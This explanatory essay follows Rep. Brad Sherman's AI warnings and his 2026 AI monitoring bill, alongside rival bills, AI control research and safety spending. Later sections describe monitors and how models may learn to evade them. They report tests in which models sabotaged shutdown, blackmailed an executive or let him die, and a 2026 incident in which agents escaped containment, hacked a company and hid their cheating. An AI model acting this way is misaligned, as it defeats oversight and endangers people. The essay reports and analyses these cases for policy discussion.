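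His example of a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain, designed to beat his listeners' grandchildren on the law school admission test, is weaker still. A human brain weighs about three pounds and a sperm whale's around 17, but no whale has shown anything like human reasoning, so size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Selection could also work on machines, even without DNA. If people keep and copy the programs that are hardest to remove, later programs may behave as if they wanted to survive.

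Sherman says that the last time a higher intelligence arose, it "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals". Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory, but researchers still dispute the cause. They lived in small, scattered groups and may have suffered from inbreeding, a changing climate or new diseases as well as competition. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans, and it is uncertain how much less intelligent they were, if at all.

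Geneticists reported in 2010 that Neanderthals and modern humans had interbred, and most people of non-African descent carry a small amount of Neanderthal DNA. The comparison illustrates how a species can lose its place to a close rival, but it is one disputed case and cannot show that intelligence decided the outcome. Humanity's treatment of other great apes would be a better example for Sherman. People have pushed chimpanzees and gorillas close to extinction mainly by taking their land and hunting them, without any general wish to eliminate them.

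The premises make a successor species possible, but they don't show that one is likely within a given period. Sherman was less certain about the outcome than his title suggests. In 2003 he had asked whether humanity's replacement would be carbon-based or silicon-based. In the later text he expects combinations of the two, with drugs, altered DNA and computer implants that first cure disease and then enhance healthy people. This is close to what Kurzweil had told him at the hearing. He doesn't rule out creating a new species, though he ends by saying, "I don't know whether to cry or rejoice". He wants society to secure the benefits of the technology, then pause and decide.

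### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sherman compared AI with nuclear weapons before he ran the nonproliferation subcommittee. At the April 2003 hearing, he noted that the need to stop nuclear weapons from spreading arose less than a decade after Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb. Einstein signed the letter in August 1939, and the United States used the bomb in August 1945. Sherman told The Hill that the Einsteins of his own time owed the public more than six years' notice.

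Sherman used the subcommittee post, which he held from 2007, to hold a 2008 hearing on international control of human modification. The post also gave him a possible remedy. He later said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, might be a model for controlling both AI and genetic engineering. Under the treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty did not stop every country that wanted a bomb, but far fewer have one than many experts feared in the 1960s.

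Sherman also points out that the world saw what nuclear weapons could do before it had nuclear power or nuclear medicine, whereas the benefits of AI and genetic engineering will come long before the worst dangers. He treats this as good news because it leaves time to think. But the delay may also make control harder, because companies and patients will depend on the technology by the time governments want to restrict it.

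Inspection would also be difficult. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, while anyone with a copy of a program can copy it again. Inspectors could count the large stocks of advanced chips used to train powerful AI, which are easier to find, but they would also need to know which systems were dangerous. Sherman's proposed dividing line is ambition, which would separate a useful product from a weapon as enrichment levels do for uranium. Inspectors can measure enrichment with instruments, but they have no agreed way to measure ambition.

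Sherman raised his concern with the Science Committee again in a statement on May 17, 2019. The 2003 AI clause was still in the U.S. Code (2018), with its wording unchanged.

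## From speeches to a bill, 2023 to 2026

### The 10% proposal

Sherman took his warning to the House floor on April 28, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Speaker Kevin McCarthy had gathered House members to hear two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, explain the technology. Sherman accepted that ChatGPT could pass the Turing test, which a computer passes if a person chatting with it by text cannot tell it from a human. But he thought it cheated by imitating replies that people had already written on the internet. He compared it to a parrot and expected it to take decades before a machine was intelligent in the sense he meant.

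He proposed spending 10% of all AI research money on preventing and monitoring self-awareness, volition and ambition. That was twice the share he had sought in 2003 for research on nanotechnology's social effects. He did not say whose money he meant. The federal government was then spending roughly $3 billion a year on civilian AI research, so 10% would have been about $300 million. If he also meant company research, the total would have been billions of dollars.

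Sherman also suggested watching for an AI's awareness that people are monitoring it. This matters because a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Developers have since found models whose written reasoning includes statements that they are probably being tested.

He was stricter about genetic engineering than about AI. He wanted rules that would let engineers prevent intellectual disability but forbid them to create intelligence above the human average. For AI he asked only for research, presumably because he thought ambition came with DNA but not with computers.

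Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had recently called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Sherman did not expect a pause and thought one would achieve little, since the country had already wasted 23 years.

### The book and the bill

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Sherman later held up a copy at a congressional hearing, recommended it and complained that AI companies were not focused on its subject.

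Soares then advised Sherman on the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act. Sherman had been advised not to mention AI in his commencement address at UCLA on June 14, 2026, but he told the graduates that he had "recently introduced" the bill and called it "the most important legislation that I'll ever introduce".

The bill would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at NIST, according to *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a summary from the Office of Rep. Brad Sherman. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for five traits, and to prevent them:

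- self-awareness
- ambition
- self-preservation
- self-replication
- setting their own goals and objectives

The summary names no cosponsors and gives no authorised sum, though it says it is time to start spending "a few million" on defence against AI. That is about a hundredth of what Sherman asked for in 2023, even on the narrowest reading of his proposal. Congress has not passed the bill, and even if it did, the grants would need money from a separate appropriations law.

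NIST is a sensible place for the work because it mainly works on measurement and already includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. But NIST mostly writes voluntary standards. Even if its researchers found a reliable way to detect ambition, nothing in Sherman's summary would require a company to use it.

Sherman's remedy is also much milder than the one in the book he recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, while Sherman's bill funds domestic research. He told the graduates that a pause was unlikely because "we will be told if we don't do it, China will", though he urged cooperation with all nations to keep the power of intelligence "a human monopoly".

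### A small box on top of the big box

At UCLA, Sherman described the research as an effort to build "the small box on top of the big box". The small box would monitor the AI, which is the big box, for self-awareness, ambition, survival instinct and self-direction, and would prevent these traits.

Engineers already build simple versions of this, in which a second program, often a smaller AI model, checks what the main model writes and does, and blocks an action or alerts a person if something looks wrong. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, have studied these setups since 2023 under the name "AI control". They assume that the main model may be working against its owners and ask whether a weaker but more trustworthy monitor can still catch it.

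One difficulty is that harmful actions are rare. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

harmful actions caught = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and five harmful actions would still get through. People who check thousands of false alarms tend to stop checking carefully. A monitor that required stronger evidence before raising an alarm would produce fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions.

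The main model may also learn what the monitor detects. If developers train a model to avoid setting off the alarm, they may teach it to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. These problems are good reasons to fund research, but they also make it doubtful that a few million dollars would buy a finished small box.

### The changing forecasts

Sherman has cited or made four different forecasts of when machines would exceed human intelligence.

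| Year | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | About 25 years, as Sherman later summarised the Science Committee testimony | About 2028 |
| 2005 | "Roughly three decades" | About 2035 |
| 2023 | The second half of the century | After 2050 |
| 2026 | "Within a few years", which his office attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others | Around 2030 |

In 2023 he forecast a date at least 15 years later than the one he had given in 2005, although chatbots had just become a mass product. The 2023 forecast now looks much too late. AI systems outdo most specialists on many well-defined problems in mathematics and programming, and the largest laboratories use them to run experiments and write code. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence,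 according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term usually means roughly human-level ability across most tasks, which is less than superintelligence.

The dates forecast in 2003 and 2005 have held up better and may prove roughly right, though the 2005 forecast was for a "self-aware" computer and there is no agreed test for self-awareness. At UCLA in 2026, Sherman joked that the 2005 forecast made him a prophet, but he did not mention the 2023 forecast.

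The shorter forecast also leaves less time for his bill to work. In 2003 he argued that society would need more than a decade to work out a response. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the bill's programme may finish too late, because it must first get through Congress, then obtain money, award grants and wait for results.

### Whether computers mind being unplugged

In 2023 Sherman said that if you told the largest computer you planned to unplug it and sell it for parts, it would help you work out the price. He repeated the point in 2026, telling the graduates that the most powerful computers "don't seem to care if you unplug them". He compared such a machine to a mind that does not care whether it continues to exist, an idea he admitted was an oversimplified version of Zen Buddhism.

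Tests had cast doubt on this by 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave AI models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script in a share of the runs, in some cases even after being told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Many tried to blackmail the executive. In a more extreme version, some cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

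Both sets of researchers had designed their tests to provoke bad behaviour. The models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story, and Anthropic's scenario left them few other ways to reach their goal. The tests show that models can behave this way, but they don't measure how often models would do so in ordinary use.

A July 2026 incident was harder to dismiss. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that they were looking for answers to an assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The agents put a task ahead of human control, though they were not trying to survive.

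Sherman's claim therefore no longer holds as a general rule. A chatbot may well help its owner price the parts, but an agent with an unfinished job may obstruct them. His office's summary of the bill also suggests this, citing models capable of deception, cheating and "plotting to murder" in pursuit of a single goal.

### Spending on control

Sherman told the graduates that humanity was devoting trillions of dollars to making AI more powerful and "basically nothing" to making sure that people could control it. Nobody publishes a full account of safety spending, but the available figures give a sense of scale. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, planned to give about $40 million in one round of grants for technical safety research. Together these come to roughly $130 million. Amazon,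 Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI:

$130 million ÷ $410 billion ≈ 0.03%

This leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, which are probably the largest source of such work. But even if they spent ten times as much as these two funders combined, the share would still be below 0.4%. So Sherman is right about the proportion, but hundreds of millions of dollars is not "basically nothing".

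His office goes further, saying that companies do very little safety research and that what they do deals mainly with moderate harms such as risks to privacy. That is wrong about the leading laboratories. Anthropic's researchers ran the test in which models let an executive die, and several companies employ teams that study deception and loss of control.

Sherman has a better case when he argues that companies cannot be relied on to keep funding such work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

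### Whether self-awareness is the trait to watch

Sherman says the danger begins when AI stops being a tool and becomes a "creature" with its own objectives. In the UCLA address he summarised Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that a self-aware, self-directed AI would find people "annoying and threatening". But they argue that training gives an AI goals nobody chose, and that a sufficiently capable system would pursue them at humanity's expense, much as a builder destroys an anthill without disliking ants. Their argument does not require the AI to be self-aware or to find people annoying.

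The Hugging Face incident fits their account better than his. The agents found a forbidden way to complete their assignment and used it, which doesn't require an inner life. A monitor that looked only for self-awareness might have missed this, but it could have detected the attempts to break out of the test if it had looked for them.

A more limited kind of self-awareness does matter. If a model can work out that it is an AI, that people are testing it and that they may retrain it, it has the information it needs to deceive them. Researchers can measure this awareness by asking a model to distinguish tests from real use, without settling whether it has experiences.

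Sherman's drafting has moved some way towards this view. Four days after the UCLA address, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed widening a definition in the annual defence bill to cover AI that might meet any one of four criteria. The first is the ability to threaten the continuity of government or cause a widespread loss of human control. The second is a sign of self-awareness, such as the use of a lasting "internal model of itself". The third covers signs of ambition, including hacking and deception. The fourth covers shutdown avoidance and self-preservation "as an instrumental strategy", meaning as a step towards another goal.

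The fourth criterion answers much of the objection to his washing machine comparison, but some of the other criteria are too broad. An ordinary agent that keeps notes on its own abilities might count as self-aware, and a program that security staff use to test their own network might count as ambitious because it hacks.

A second *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have stated, without legal force, that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control these traits. Neither proposal appears to have reached a vote. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists the amendment on criteria as submitted but not cleared for the floor. The list of cleared amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* has no entry for Sherman.

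### Rival bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a firmer bill in 2025, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI before its release. The department would then use the results to recommend permanent rules on risks such as self-replication and "scheming behaviors", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers similar subjects to Sherman's, but it would give the government a say over whether a product reaches the market.

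The Hugging Face incident prompted Ted Lieu, a Los Angeles County Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

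Sherman's research would complement an off switch, because officials need to know that a system is dangerous before they can order a shutdown, and better monitoring could reveal that. But a developer can switch off only the copies it controls, not copies the model has made of itself elsewhere or copies outsiders have downloaded.

On August 31, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which covers AI systems that help build their successors. CAISI would track how well AI does research on AI and could ask developers how much of that work they complete without human review, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Sherman described this feedback loop in 2007. The bill would measure how fast the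 loop runs, which is easier to define than an AI's ambition, though a system that improves quickly is not necessarily disobedient.

The strictest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported on September 23. Unlike research or an off switch, a ban would not depend on anyone learning to control a superintelligence. But it would be hard to enforce, because officials would have to decide which systems were approaching the limit before any crossed it, and other countries would have to agree.

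Sherman's office had called any future pause unlikely, but that judgement looked less secure by autumn. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. By September Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced work.

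### The September alarm and the sceptics

The Sanders bill followed two weeks of alarm about AI. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in the Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Solender did not mention Sherman.

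Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to make his warning, so advertising is a poor explanation for it. Some people regard such warnings as advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and that may be true of some corporate statements.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more substantial case in 2025, arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will take decades to spread through the economy because institutions change slowly and businesses must learn to use it safely. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system can be very good at solving problems and still have no access to money, machinery or weapons unless people provide it. People can limit that access with audits, permissions and ordinary computer security. This challenges Sherman's claim that intelligence is "the most powerful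 thing on Earth".

July's events weaken that reply but don't refute it. The agents got past security meant to contain them and broke into a company, but anyone who predicts human extinction still has to explain how an AI would go from that to killing everyone while people were trying to stop it.

Sherman's bill is easier to defend to a sceptic than a ban is. If the danger is small, the government loses a few million dollars and probably learns something useful about how AI systems fail. A mistaken ban could delay medical treatments and other benefits for years. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, warned that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent lawmaking.

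A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI because its staff could learn the subject for everyone else. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed the committee, and Lieu had privately pitched it to House Democratic leaders.
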